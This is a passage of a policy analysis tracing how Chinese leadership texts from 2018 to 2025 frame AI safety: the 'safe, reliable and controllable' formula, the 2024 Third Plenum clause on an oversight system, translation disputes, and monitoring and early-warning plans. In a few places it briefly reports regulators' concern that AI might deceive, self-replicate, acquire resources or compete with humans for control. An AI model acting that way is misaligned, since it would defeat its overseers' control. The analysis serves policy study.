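The formula itself returned in August, in Xi's speech to the BRICS summit in Johannesburg, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2023). He raised AI in his passage on political and security cooperation, shortly after discussing the war in Ukraine, rather than in his passage on business and financial cooperation, where he mentioned the digital economy. He asked the group to prevent risks together and agree on standards, "so as to make AI technologies more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' (2023) account of the speech also includes a request for "an international mechanism with wide participation".

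Two months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative has a preamble and 11 proposals to other governments. The sentence with the formula is almost unchanged from the Johannesburg speech. The Chinese text introduces it with "we reiterate" (我们重申), while the official English version has "We call on all countries".

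| Text | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 readout | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |
| 2023 Initiative | 不断提升人工智能技术的安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology |

Xi used a weaker verb in 2023 than in 2018. He had told officials in 2018 to *ensure* that AI was safe, but in 2023 he asked countries to keep making it safer, which any government could claim to be doing. The wording may have changed only because he was addressing foreign states rather than instructing subordinates.

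The fourth quality, fairness (公平性), is new to the formula but not to Chinese AI policy, since both of the committee's documents had sections on it. One of the 11 proposals deals with bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. Others deal with fairness between states, including equal rights to develop AI and a larger voice for developing countries. The official translation, "equitable", and the audience both fit fairness between states better.

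The fifth proposal in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* covers human control and the testing of AI systems according to their level of risk. In the English text, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese text, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, uses the same 16 characters as the 2021 norms. The words that follow, about technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, match the fifth of the 2019 principles. The Initiative evidently draws on the committee's work.

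The Initiative left out the right to halt an AI system at any time, which came with human control in 2021. It makes control a responsibility of "R&D entities" (研发主体), the companies and institutes that build AI, so a person who wants a system stopped would have to rely on its developer. Xi was still using the same 16-character phrase in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a Xinhua commentary on the speech.

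Much of the rest concerns relations between states, and a government with no interest in AI safety could have endorsed most of these positions. The Chinese government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off the supply of AI technology, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. It supported talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI.

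China went further on 1 November, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. A vice-minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and that problems of control were one source of the danger. No Chinese leadership text of 2023 is as explicit about these risks. But Britain, as host, led the negotiations over the wording, so the signature is better evidence of what Beijing was willing to accept than of what worried the Politburo.

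### Alarm at the technology, or concern for information and security?

One explanation for this burst of activity is that ChatGPT frightened the leadership. The timing fits, since the Politburo named general-purpose AI five months after the chatbot's release, apparently for the first time. In October the Chinese government wrote of risks that are "difficult to foresee" (难以预知) and said that governing AI bears on the fate of all humanity. In its plans that spring, Beijing's city government also took an interest in "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), the problem of making a model pursue what people actually want. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI consider this problem central.

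Most of the relevant language is older than ChatGPT, though. Xi cited Hawking's warning at the 2018 Politburo session, and the committee wrote about advanced future AI in 2019 and human control in 2021. ChatGPT may well have made these ideas seem more urgent. None of the leadership's own texts from 2023 describes a machine escaping human control. Xi did use the word for loss of control (失控) in a speech to the Politburo that *Qiushi* published in May, but he was referring to "risks of every kind" (各种风险) in a passage that does not mention AI.

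The other explanation is that the leaders saw a threat to their control of information and to national security more broadly. ChatGPT could answer political questions in fluent Chinese, and Chinese censors had no power over the American company that owned it. On 11 April 2023, 17 days before the Politburo meeting, China's internet regulator published draft rules requiring the output of generative AI to reflect "core socialist values". In May the National Security Commission listed AI right after political security. The Initiative's clause against manipulating public opinion reflects the same worry in diplomatic language.

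The second explanation clearly fits May better. Neither explanation fits April very well, because the Politburo mainly wanted China to catch up. The evidence from October and November is mixed, and some of it reflects China's wish to have a say in international rules before other countries wrote them.

The two worries can also coexist, since a model that its developers cannot steer is a problem for censors as well as safety researchers. Officials' requirements are a better guide to their priorities than the topics they mentioned, and Beijing's plans include both. According to Heide, the city wanted more research on intent alignment, but models with "social mobilisation capabilities" (社会动员能力), meaning that they could sway public opinion on a large scale, would have to pass a security assessment by regulators.

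## July 2024: the Third Plenum calls for a system to oversee AI safety

In 2023 China's leaders had raised AI's risks with economic officials, security officials and foreign governments in turn. The Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted a national reform plan, the Decision, which Xinhua released on 21 July. In one clause of 12 Chinese characters, the Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

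### Why officials must act on a Decision

After a plenum, officials have a list of things to do, whereas after a study session they study Xi's speech and pledge support. According to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a guide for the ChinaTalk newsletter, the Decision contains 300 reforms, all due by 2029. The Decision's last chapter makes Party committees at every level responsible for carrying them out in their own regions and departments. In the official English text, the Central Committee calls for "full compliance with its orders and prohibitions".

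The day after the plenum closed, the Party group that leads the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, met to study the Decision. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the group called the Decision a "programmatic document" (纲领性文件) and told the legislature's staff to advance the tasks "ordered by the Plenum".

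The drafting process adds to the Decision's weight. *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), by the consultancy Hutong Research, reports that Xi chaired the drafting group from November 2023, with three other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee as his deputies. The text went through eight months of drafting and then a vote of the Central Committee, whereas a study-session speech needs only Xi's approval.

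The obligation is political, though, because the Decision is not a law and courts cannot enforce it against companies. The 2029 deadline applies to the whole package, and the AI safety clause has no ministry, budget or date of its own.

### Where the two AI passages stand

AI comes up four times in the Decision. It appears in a list of strategic industries, next to aviation and quantum technology, and in a list of subjects for cooperation with Belt and Road countries. The other two passages are about governing it.

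| | Generative AI | AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| Official English | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Chapter | X, on culture | XIII, on national security |
| Item | 40, on governing cyberspace | 51, on "public security governance" |
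| Neighbouring subjects | Online content, the media, public opinion, protection of minors | Disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological risks, cybersecurity |

The Chinese term in the title of item 51, 公共安全, covers things like floods, factory explosions and contaminated food. The English title translates it as "public security", which could mislead because it suggests the police. The next item covers crime and public order.

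None of the four passages contains the formula. The Decision does use the word *kekong* (可控), but in a call for supply chains that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), the phrase about dependence on foreign suppliers. The Party's translators gave that phrase yet another English version, "self-supporting and risk-controllable".

In Item 51, the Committee called only for oversight of AI, whereas it called for better "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biological risks and a better chain of command for public emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* later described the AI wording as vague compared with Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

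### From a quality to an institution

| | Formula (2018) | Decision (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| Verb | 确保, ensure | 建立, establish |
| Object | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | A system of supervision and regulation for AI safety |

Unlike the formula, which describes what AI should be like, the clause describes something the state should build. It omits "reliable" and "controllable" and uses *anquan* (安全) as part of an institution's name rather than as an adjective describing AI. This makes the promise easier to check. It is hard to show whether China's AI is controllable, but it should be possible to see in 2029 whether an oversight system exists.

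The 2018 readout had also mentioned laws and institutions, along with ethics, in one general sentence. The more specific proposal dates from 2017, when the State Council's plan called for a 人工智能安全监管和评估体系, a system for AI safety oversight and assessment. The fuller text of Xi's 2018 speech repeats it. In the Decision, the Central Committee kept the first eight characters, left out "assessment" and replaced 体系, a loose word for a system or framework, with 制度, which suggests settled rules. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, traces the proposal to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but the State Council had made it six years earlier. In 2024 the proposal appeared for the first time in a document of this rank.

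The change from a quality to an institution may not reflect greater concern about AI safety. Tracking People's Daily's *Breaking Down the Third Plenum Communique* highlights the emphasis on "institution building" in the plenum's first public summary, and most of the Decision consists of systems and mechanisms to set up or improve. Any clause on AI would probably have taken this form, however worried the leaders were. The inclusion of AI safety at all is better evidence of their concern than the wording of the clause.

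### Five translations of one noun

The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). Matt Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment article, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), translates the call for an AI safety oversight system more literally. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) and CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translation of the Party's explanatory book, each word it differently. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li 2025), an article by two scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses a fifth version in its English title.

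| Translator | English for 人工智能安全监管制度 | What a reader may take it to mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official text | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | The state will watch over a technology that could cause harm |
| Sheehan | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Companies will face binding safety rules |
| Bloomberg | "AI security supervision system" | The state will guard against hackers, spies or dissent |
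| CSIS | "AI security regulatory system" | Companies will face binding security rules |
| Zhang and Li | "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" | China will create a new agency |

The official translators added "to ensure", which has no counterpart in the Chinese clause and may lead readers who know the formula to think the original alludes to it. "Oversight" is also milder than 监管, the usual Chinese word for what a financial or drug regulator does, so Sheehan's version is closer on this point.

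The official English translation uses "safety". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, points out that translators of some earlier documents had written "security". The choice looks deliberate, because in the sentence just before it the translators used both words, "biosafety and biosecurity", for biological risks. But they were writing for foreigners, less than a year after Britain's AI Safety Summit had made "AI safety" the standard international term. Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, which could mean either safety or security.

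The word "security" in the other versions is even weaker evidence, because CSIS's translators render *anquan* as "security", "safety" and "safe" within a single answer, and they call the British meeting the "AI Security Summit". Zhang and Li's title uses the word "regulator", but their Chinese abstract describes government working alongside markets and community bodies, not a single agency.

### What the explanatory book adds

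The book contains about a hundred questions and answers for officials who have to study the Decision. CSIS credits it to teams at two Party presses, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI writes in *AI Policy in China* (2024) that Xi and other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee co-edited the study materials. Either way, the book is the closest thing to an official explanation of the clause.

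The answer on AI safety sets out reasons for having an oversight system. One concerns the quality of growth. The editors call AI an important engine of the economy and then warn against "development first, governance later" (先发展、后治理), which recalls a common Chinese phrase about polluting first and cleaning up afterwards. AI is disruptive, they write, and may carry safety risks that are hard to foresee (难以预料). They want China to give up growth that sacrifices safety and to govern AI while developing it. They propose to:

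- do more strategic research on AI and more "forward-looking prevention" (前瞻预防), and set limits on its development
- examine every "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots
- deal promptly with any problems that turn up

The paragraph ends with the exact phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", so the book treats AI of that kind as the purpose of the oversight system. The book does not specify an agency, test or threshold for any of these measures, so a developer could not tell from them what it would have to do.

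The editors also give an international reason for regulating AI. They write that AI affects the fate of all humanity and that other countries take its regulation seriously, citing American safety standards, European Union rules and the British summit. Ng reads these references as approving, and the editors do use them to support the case for Chinese regulation. They add that China should help lead global governance and oppose "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the American description of strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. CSIS translates the phrase as "walled gardens", which obscures the allusion.

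Sheehan reports that an official explainer published with the Decision lists threats to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". All three are in the 2017 plan, and the last is unusual enough to suggest that the editors took the list from there. Sheehan found no explicit mention of "frontier" risks, the dangers that might come from the most capable models, such as loss of control. A follow-up opinion article in the *People's Daily* came closer, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on making general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Even in that newspaper, an opinion article carries less authority than an official explainer.

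### Safety from what?

Several specialists thought the clause marked a real change. Bit Wise quotes Sheehan's first reaction, that it was "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leaders. Ng called it "one of the strongest public signals" of such concern. The China Media Project wrote that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda". Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), made the strongest claim, citing the Decision as evidence that the leaders were increasingly wary of catastrophic risks.

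Hutong Research came to the opposite conclusion the day after the Decision appeared, writing that Beijing still looked at AI governance "from a content-centric lens". Hutong argued that China had built an elaborate system for controlling what people read and post online, and that the system's success encouraged regulators to extend it to AI. Party officials could easily understand the political danger of unpredictable generated text.

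Hutong's case rests on the passage about generative AI, and its reading of that passage is convincing. The Committee placed the passage among instructions on media and public opinion. The clause on AI safety comes three chapters later, and nothing near it concerns speech. Sheehan wrote that he could "say with confidence" that the clause does not refer to generated content, and the text supports him. The one complication is that the same sentence also covers cybersecurity, and the agency in charge of cybersecurity, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also the country's main internet censor.

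The clause's position in the text suggests that it concerns safety rather than content control, but does not show that the leaders had catastrophe in mind. Sheehan infers from the neighbouring items that they were thinking of large-scale threats to the public. But the same item covers food inspection and workplace safety, which are mostly everyday matters. A driverless car that hits pedestrians or a medical program that recommends the wrong dose would fit there as well as a model that escapes its operators.

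Sheehan also argued, in an interview with Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the meaning of *anquan* had changed. He said that when the Party discussed AI, it had mostly used the word to refer to ideology, political stability and content, but had begun to use it more as Western researchers use "safety". This overstates the contrast, since in the fuller text of his 2018 speech Xi used the formula straight after citing Stephen Hawking's warning about powerful AI. Sheehan's claim is better supported for published documents of this rank, in which he had not previously seen AI safety used to mean public safety.

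He told Colville that "we don't really know" what the leaders themselves understood. The evidence that scientists' warnings reached them is circumstantial. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, argued in a paper he co-wrote in 2021 that an AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe by default, unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner to whom Xi had sent a personal letter, called for much more safety research at the World AI Conference a few weeks before the plenum. At the same conference Gao described general AI as a distant possibility, so the leaders may have been hearing different messages.

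### What officials did next

Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration, was the first official to spell out what the Decision meant for AI, in a Xinhua interview on 12 August about the plenum and cyberspace. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises his three aims for AI, in this order: develop China's own large models and computing power, guide the use of AI in different industries, and keep to safety "bottom lines". For the last, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent misuse of AI, namely fake information, leaks of personal information and violations of intellectual property.

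Apart from the reference to emergency response, this fits Hutong's reading better than Sheehan's. But Zhuang was speaking about the internet as its regulator, and his agency had an obvious interest in treating the new oversight system as an extension of its existing work. Other ministries may have seen the system differently.

On 9 September TC260, the same agency's committee for cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (人工智能安全治理框架). The framework divides AI risks into those that come from the technology itself (models, data and systems) and those that come from its use (in cyberspace, the physical world, what people believe, and ethics). According to the China Media Project, the risks include false answers, discrimination, leaked state secrets, threats to "ideological security" (意识形态安全), and foreign governments cutting off AI supplies. The last risk TC260 listed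 was that an AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

TC260, a body under China's internet censor, had described loss of control in stronger terms than any leader had used in public. The same officials were working on both content control and safety, but they had done far more on content. Concordia AI found that few of the Framework's technical measures dealt with frontier risks, though TC260 did recommend research into how models reach their answers, sharing of information about accidents, and international standards.

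The Framework is not binding. The China Media Project called it "a roadmap — or even a wishlist", and AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as mainly for the private sector. It is not clear that the Framework resulted from the plenum. According to its introduction, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee wrote it to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 has since revised it twice. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reported the second version, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the third in September 2026.

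The rules that companies had to obey in 2024 were mostly about content. Under regulations from July 2023, developers had to register public chatbots and image generators. They gave regulators access to each model before release and tested it with questions on matters such as "core socialist values" and discrimination. Concordia AI's review of the year counts 238 registrations in 2024, out of 302 since the rules began. Guidance on extreme risks was much weaker. In February 2024, TC260 issued the technical document behind these tests, which advised developers to watch for "long-term risks" such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. According to Ng, the first draft of a national standard based on that document, issued in May, left those risks out.

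Sheehan had suggested that one sign to watch for was a national body like the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The government had not created one by the end of 2024. Beijing's city government opened an institute for AI safety and governance in September, but Shanghai's similar laboratory dates from 8 July, a week before the plenum. Legislation was also slow. In July, an official of the legislature indicated that it would rather adapt existing rules than rush out a general AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the legislature added risk monitoring and safety oversight for AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025.

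The Chinese and US governments held a first round of talks on AI in May 2024. In November, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had nothing to do with censorship, and it shows that Xi was willing to accept a limit on at least one military use of AI. But it restricts only what governments hand over to machines, and does not deal with the danger TC260 had described two months earlier, that a model might act against its operators' wishes. The two leaders also announced no way to verify compliance.

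In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of Xi's three deputies in the group that drafted the Decision, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared safety measures to the brakes on a car and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a probable danger with a large impact. He also wanted the world to learn from the United Nations' handling of nuclear security and biosafety. Ding was addressing foreigners and was not explaining the Decision, but his comparison with biosafety matches item 51, which mentions AI alongside biosafety.

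## April 2025: a full paragraph on risk

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after Ding Xuexiang spoke in Davos. Chinese leaders had several new reasons to return to the subject, only some of which concerned safety.

### From Davos to the Politburo

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that had kept a low profile, had released impressive models in December 2024 and January 2025, and its success caught the attention of the country's top leaders. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor points out that if the Party began planning a study session in January, it would have been ready in April.

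By then, the United States and its allies had restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years. Washington was also preparing a rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. Triolo, writing in DigiChina's forum on the session, expected the rule to give Washington a veto over where companies could develop advanced AI.

Ding compared safety measures to a car's brakes in reply to a question from Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum's founder, as Cao reported in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (2025). The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai published an official English account of his answer in *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Ding added that China would stay out of "excessive international competition" and already had "robust" regulation, and he wanted the United Nations to lead in writing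 "strong and effective rules".

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, no top Chinese leader had previously used "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" about international rivalry over AI. Officials have rarely called a specific risk a "gray rhino", and when they did in finance, concrete measures tended to follow. That precedent may not apply to AI rivalry, because Beijing can regulate its own banks but not a race between countries. A warning against racing also suited the Chinese government because it objected to American chip controls.

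In February China added AI to its planning for emergencies. On the 25th, Xinhua published the main contents of a new National Emergency Response Plan (国家突发事件总体应急预案), which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had issued to replace one from 2005. The plan covers emergencies from floods to terrorism. "AI safety" (人工智能安全) appears in it once, at the end of a long list of things for officials to monitor, after earthquakes, animal diseases, unusual movements in finance and the security of network data. Three days later Xi held the study session on public order at which he grouped AI with food safety and workplace accidents. Concordia AI reports that he wanted officials to act early to prevent such dangers.

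Chinese researchers also gained a body to represent them abroad that month. Eight institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The eight included Tsinghua and Peking universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and a think tank under the industry ministry. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, presented the Association as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, though it was a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. The Association claimed government backing, but officials had not publicly confirmed this when Concordia AI wrote about it that spring. Concordia AI questioned whether the Association had a mandate inside China or could test models.

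### What the readout covers

The subject of the April session was "strengthening the development and supervision of AI" (加强人工智能发展和监管). The Central Committee had used the same word for supervision, 监管, in July 2024, when it called on officials to "establish" (建立) a system to oversee AI safety. Nine months later Xi asked them to "improve" (完善) the institutions that regulate AI, as if they already existed. ChinaTalk judged that the Committee's proposal had so far produced nothing substantive, so Xi may have been thinking of the 2023 rules on chatbots.

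Zheng Nanning, the lecturer, is an engineer who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to ChinaTalk's profile of him, he had called AI a double-edged sword, warned that people had used technology in the past to "cause disasters for humanity", and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with the dangers. One of the three great challenges he set for the field was to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour, an ambition that would alarm some safety researchers.

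Zheng's lecture is not public. His past remarks are weak evidence of what he told the Politburo and no evidence that he wrote any of what Xi said afterwards.

The Chinese readout has 923 characters, leaving out the headline, digits and punctuation. Its eight paragraphs divide as follows.

| Paragraph | Subject | Share of the readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The session's subject and Xi's main message | 13% |
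| 2 | The lecture and the discussion | 5% |
| 3 | AI's importance, and China's progress and weaknesses | 20% |
| 4 | Basic research, chips and software | 12% |
| 5 | Industry, computing power and data | 13% |
| 6 | Government support, education and talent | 13% |
| 7 | Risk, ending in the formula | 10% |
| 8 | International cooperation | 12% |

Xi mainly urged China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and focus on applying AI. The headline repeats self-reliance and applications but does not mention supervision or risk. It calls for "healthy and orderly" (健康有序) development, while the 2018 headline had only "healthy". However, the State Council had already used the longer phrase in its 2017 plan.

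In the first paragraph, Xi also used a new set of adjectives, saying he wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" (有益、安全、公平) direction. China's diplomatic statements of 2023 had added "fair" to the formula as a fourth adjective. In April 2025 it appears at the start of the readout instead, and the formula is back to three adjectives.

In an unusually frank sentence in the third paragraph, Xi acknowledged shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* both include the sentence. CSET's translation lacks it, so its readers see Xi telling officials to face up to gaps but don't learn what the gaps are.

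As a remedy, Xi asked in the fourth paragraph for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for AI hardware and software that would be *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or free of dependence on foreign suppliers. This paragraph is a little longer than the one on risk. An official who read only the headline and the first half of the text would have thought the session was about catching up with the United States.

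### The wording on risk

The seventh paragraph has two sentences. The first two rows of the table make up one, and the remaining four make up the other.

| Chinese | English |
| --- | --- |
| 人工智能带来前所未有发展机遇 | AI brings opportunities for development that have never existed before |
| 也带来前所未遇风险挑战 | and also risks and challenges never met before |
| 要把握人工智能发展趋势和规律 | understand the trends and laws of AI's development |
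| 加紧制定完善相关法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则 | move faster to draft and improve laws and regulations, policies, rules for applications and ethical codes |
| 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |

CSET and CSIS use "unprecedented" for both the opportunities and the risks, but the Chinese uses two different expressions. The opportunities are 前所未有, literally "never before existed", and the risks are 前所未遇, "never before met" or "encountered". Xinhua's official English also uses different wording, with "unprecedented" for the opportunities and "not seen before" for the risks.

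Describing the risks as ones nobody has met before may be no more than good style, since Chinese drafters like parallel phrases that avoid repeating a word. It may also imply that officials have no experience of handling them, which would be a good reason to set up monitoring and emergency plans. The verb matters more, because Xi spoke of "potential" risks in 2018 but told the Politburo in 2025 that AI "brings" (带来) them. Wagner and Zhou, in DigiChina's forum, thought the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented.

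### 2018 and 2025 compared

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the session | Current state and trends of AI development (人工智能发展现状和趋势) | Strengthening AI's development and supervision (加强人工智能发展和监管) |
| Name for the risks | "Potential risks" (潜在风险) | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战) |
| What to do about them | Analyse and prevent (研判和防范) | Monitor, warn and respond |
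| Verbs about law | Strengthen research (加强研究), establish and improve (建立健全) | Move faster to draft and improve (加紧制定完善) |
| Mechanisms named | None | Technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response |
| National security | Mentioned just before the formula | Not mentioned |
| Place of the safety passage | End of the last paragraph, before instructions to officials | A paragraph of its own, second from last |
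| Length of the safety passage | 95 of about 1,650 characters, just under 6% | 96 of 923 characters, just over 10% |
| International cooperation | No paragraph | A paragraph of 112 characters, 12% |
| The formula | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | The same |

The safety passage grew by only one character, to 96, but its share of the readout nearly doubled because Xinhua's summary of the whole session was much shorter in 2025. Those 96 characters include five for "Xi Jinping pointed out" and 14 on opportunities, so the text on risk is, if anything, shorter than before. "A full paragraph on risk" accurately describes the layout, but it could wrongly suggest that Xinhua reported Xi as saying much more.

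The paragraph break still matters because Xinhua begins each new subject in a readout with a phrase like "Xi Jinping pointed out". In 2018, risk shared a paragraph with education, housing and smart cities. By 2025 it was a separate subject, with the same standing as research or talent. The drafters also replaced the general request for research on legal, ethical and social issues with four kinds of rules and three mechanisms.

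The 2025 readout also drops the verb "prevent" (防范). Laws and monitoring can prevent harm, but planning an emergency response assumes that prevention sometimes fails. In the 2018 readout, officials were told to keep AI's risks from materialising, and in 2025 they were also told to prepare in case some did.

It is harder to tell why national security was no longer mentioned. Xi had discussed AI eight weeks earlier, at the study session on public order, so his drafters may have seen no need to repeat the point.

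Xi's new urgency about law contrasts with the legislature's plans. In March 2025, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, according to Concordia AI. But the phrase "laws and regulations" (法律法规) also covers rules that ministries and regulators can issue, so Xi was not necessarily asking for a general AI law.

The international paragraph is the largest addition. In 2018 other countries appeared in the readout mainly as competitors. In 2025 Xi said AI "can be an international public good" (可以是造福人类的国际公共产品), and he wanted China to help developing countries build up their technology. He also called for early agreement on global rules and standards. That wording nearly repeats Article 9 of the 2021 ethical norms, which called for a governance framework and standards with "broad consensus" (具有广泛共识).

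None of this paragraph is about danger. ChinaTalk points to a 2024 statement from Venice in which Xue Lan and other scientists called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that every country benefits when one of them reduces the risk. Xi applied the term "international public good" to AI itself, so the benefit he had in mind was access to the technology. ChinaTalk also reads his choice of "international" over "global" as a hint that China would share AI through deals between states. That argument is weaker, because Xi used "global" three times in the same paragraph.

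Xi again called AI a strategic technology leading an industrial revolution, worried about weak basic research, and counted on China's abundant data and large market. He repeated the formula character for character, including the verb "ensure" (确保), and again named no specific risk, responsible agency or deadline.

Both readouts are also summaries of longer speeches, and in 2018 Xinhua left out much of what Xi said about risk. The difference between them may partly reflect what the leadership was willing to publish, so it does not necessarily mean that Xi had become more worried.

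### Where the three systems came from

Wagner and Zhou considered the exact phrase "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" new, but pointed to earlier documents with similar mechanisms. The State Council, Xi and the science ministry's expert committee had each called for some of these measures.

| Date | Document | Monitoring | Early warning | Emergency response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
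| July 2017 | State Council plan | Yes | Yes | "Solutions" for emergencies in complex settings |
| October 2018 | Fuller text of Xi's speech | Yes | Yes | Not in the published extracts |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | Officials and suppliers | Officials | Suppliers |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Yes, naming AI | For emergencies in general | For emergencies in general |
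| April 2025 | Study-session readout | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In April 2025 Xi therefore combined in one phrase, and personally endorsed, measures that officials had been requesting separately. The February emergency plan looks like the nearest source. It covers monitoring (监测), warning (预警) and emergency response (应急响应), the same three terms Xi used, in the same order. The terms come from managing floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. In 2017 the State Council wanted AI to help officials watch for earthquakes and floods, and by 2025 AI was itself one of the risks to be monitored.

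ChinaTalk suggests a different source for Xi's language. The China AI Safety and Development Association circulated documents in Paris that included a plan for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. ChinaTalk finds Xi's language closer to these documents than to earlier policy statements, and concludes that the Party's top leaders were coming to favour the thinking of scientists like Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

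The scientists may well have had some influence. Xue had lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. But "early warning" had been in Chinese AI policy since 2017, so its appearance in both places is weak evidence of influence, and Xi did not repeat the Association's words about catastrophe. Emergency planners already had the whole sequence, so the simpler explanation is that his drafters borrowed it from them.

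### What they would involve for AI

Even the number of systems is uncertain, because the Chinese word for "system" (体系) appears only once, at the end of the phrase, and can apply to the three functions together or to each separately. CSIS translates it as one system, while CSET and Xinhua translate it as several. One body could run a single system and follow a danger from detection through recovery, while three systems would require different agencies to pass information to one another.

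The term for monitoring, 技术监测, is also ambiguous, and the translators are split between "technology monitoring" and "technical monitoring". If it means watching the technology, officials would track what new models can do, perhaps by testing whether a model can write malicious software or deceive its testers. If it means watching by technical means, companies or regulators would use software to look for faults, attacks and misuse in systems already in service. China would need both, because testing before release can't cover everything that millions of users will try.

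Some of this work had started. Regulators were already testing chatbots before release, mainly for political content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Concordia AI reports that they promised to have dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, including by trying to make them misbehave. The commitments were voluntary and had no means of enforcement.

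Early warning requires deciding in advance what should trigger an alert. The emergency plan has four warning levels (blue, yellow, orange and red) but leaves their definitions to the State Council or a department the Council chooses. Engineers can tie each colour to a water level for floods, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. Possible measures include how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon and whether it can copy itself onto other computers without permission.

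A think tank under the industry ministry was looking at foreign examples for this. When it asked the 17 companies to report on how they were carrying out their commitments, it referred them to safety policies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which tie precautions to thresholds in a model's measured abilities. The Chinese commitments put less emphasis on such thresholds than a similar set from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which three Chinese companies had signed.

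The emergency plan's warnings are also organised by area, which does not suit AI. Local governments at county level and above issue them, and each warning names the area at risk. A county can warn its residents about a river, but a fault in a popular chatbot would reach users across the country at once.

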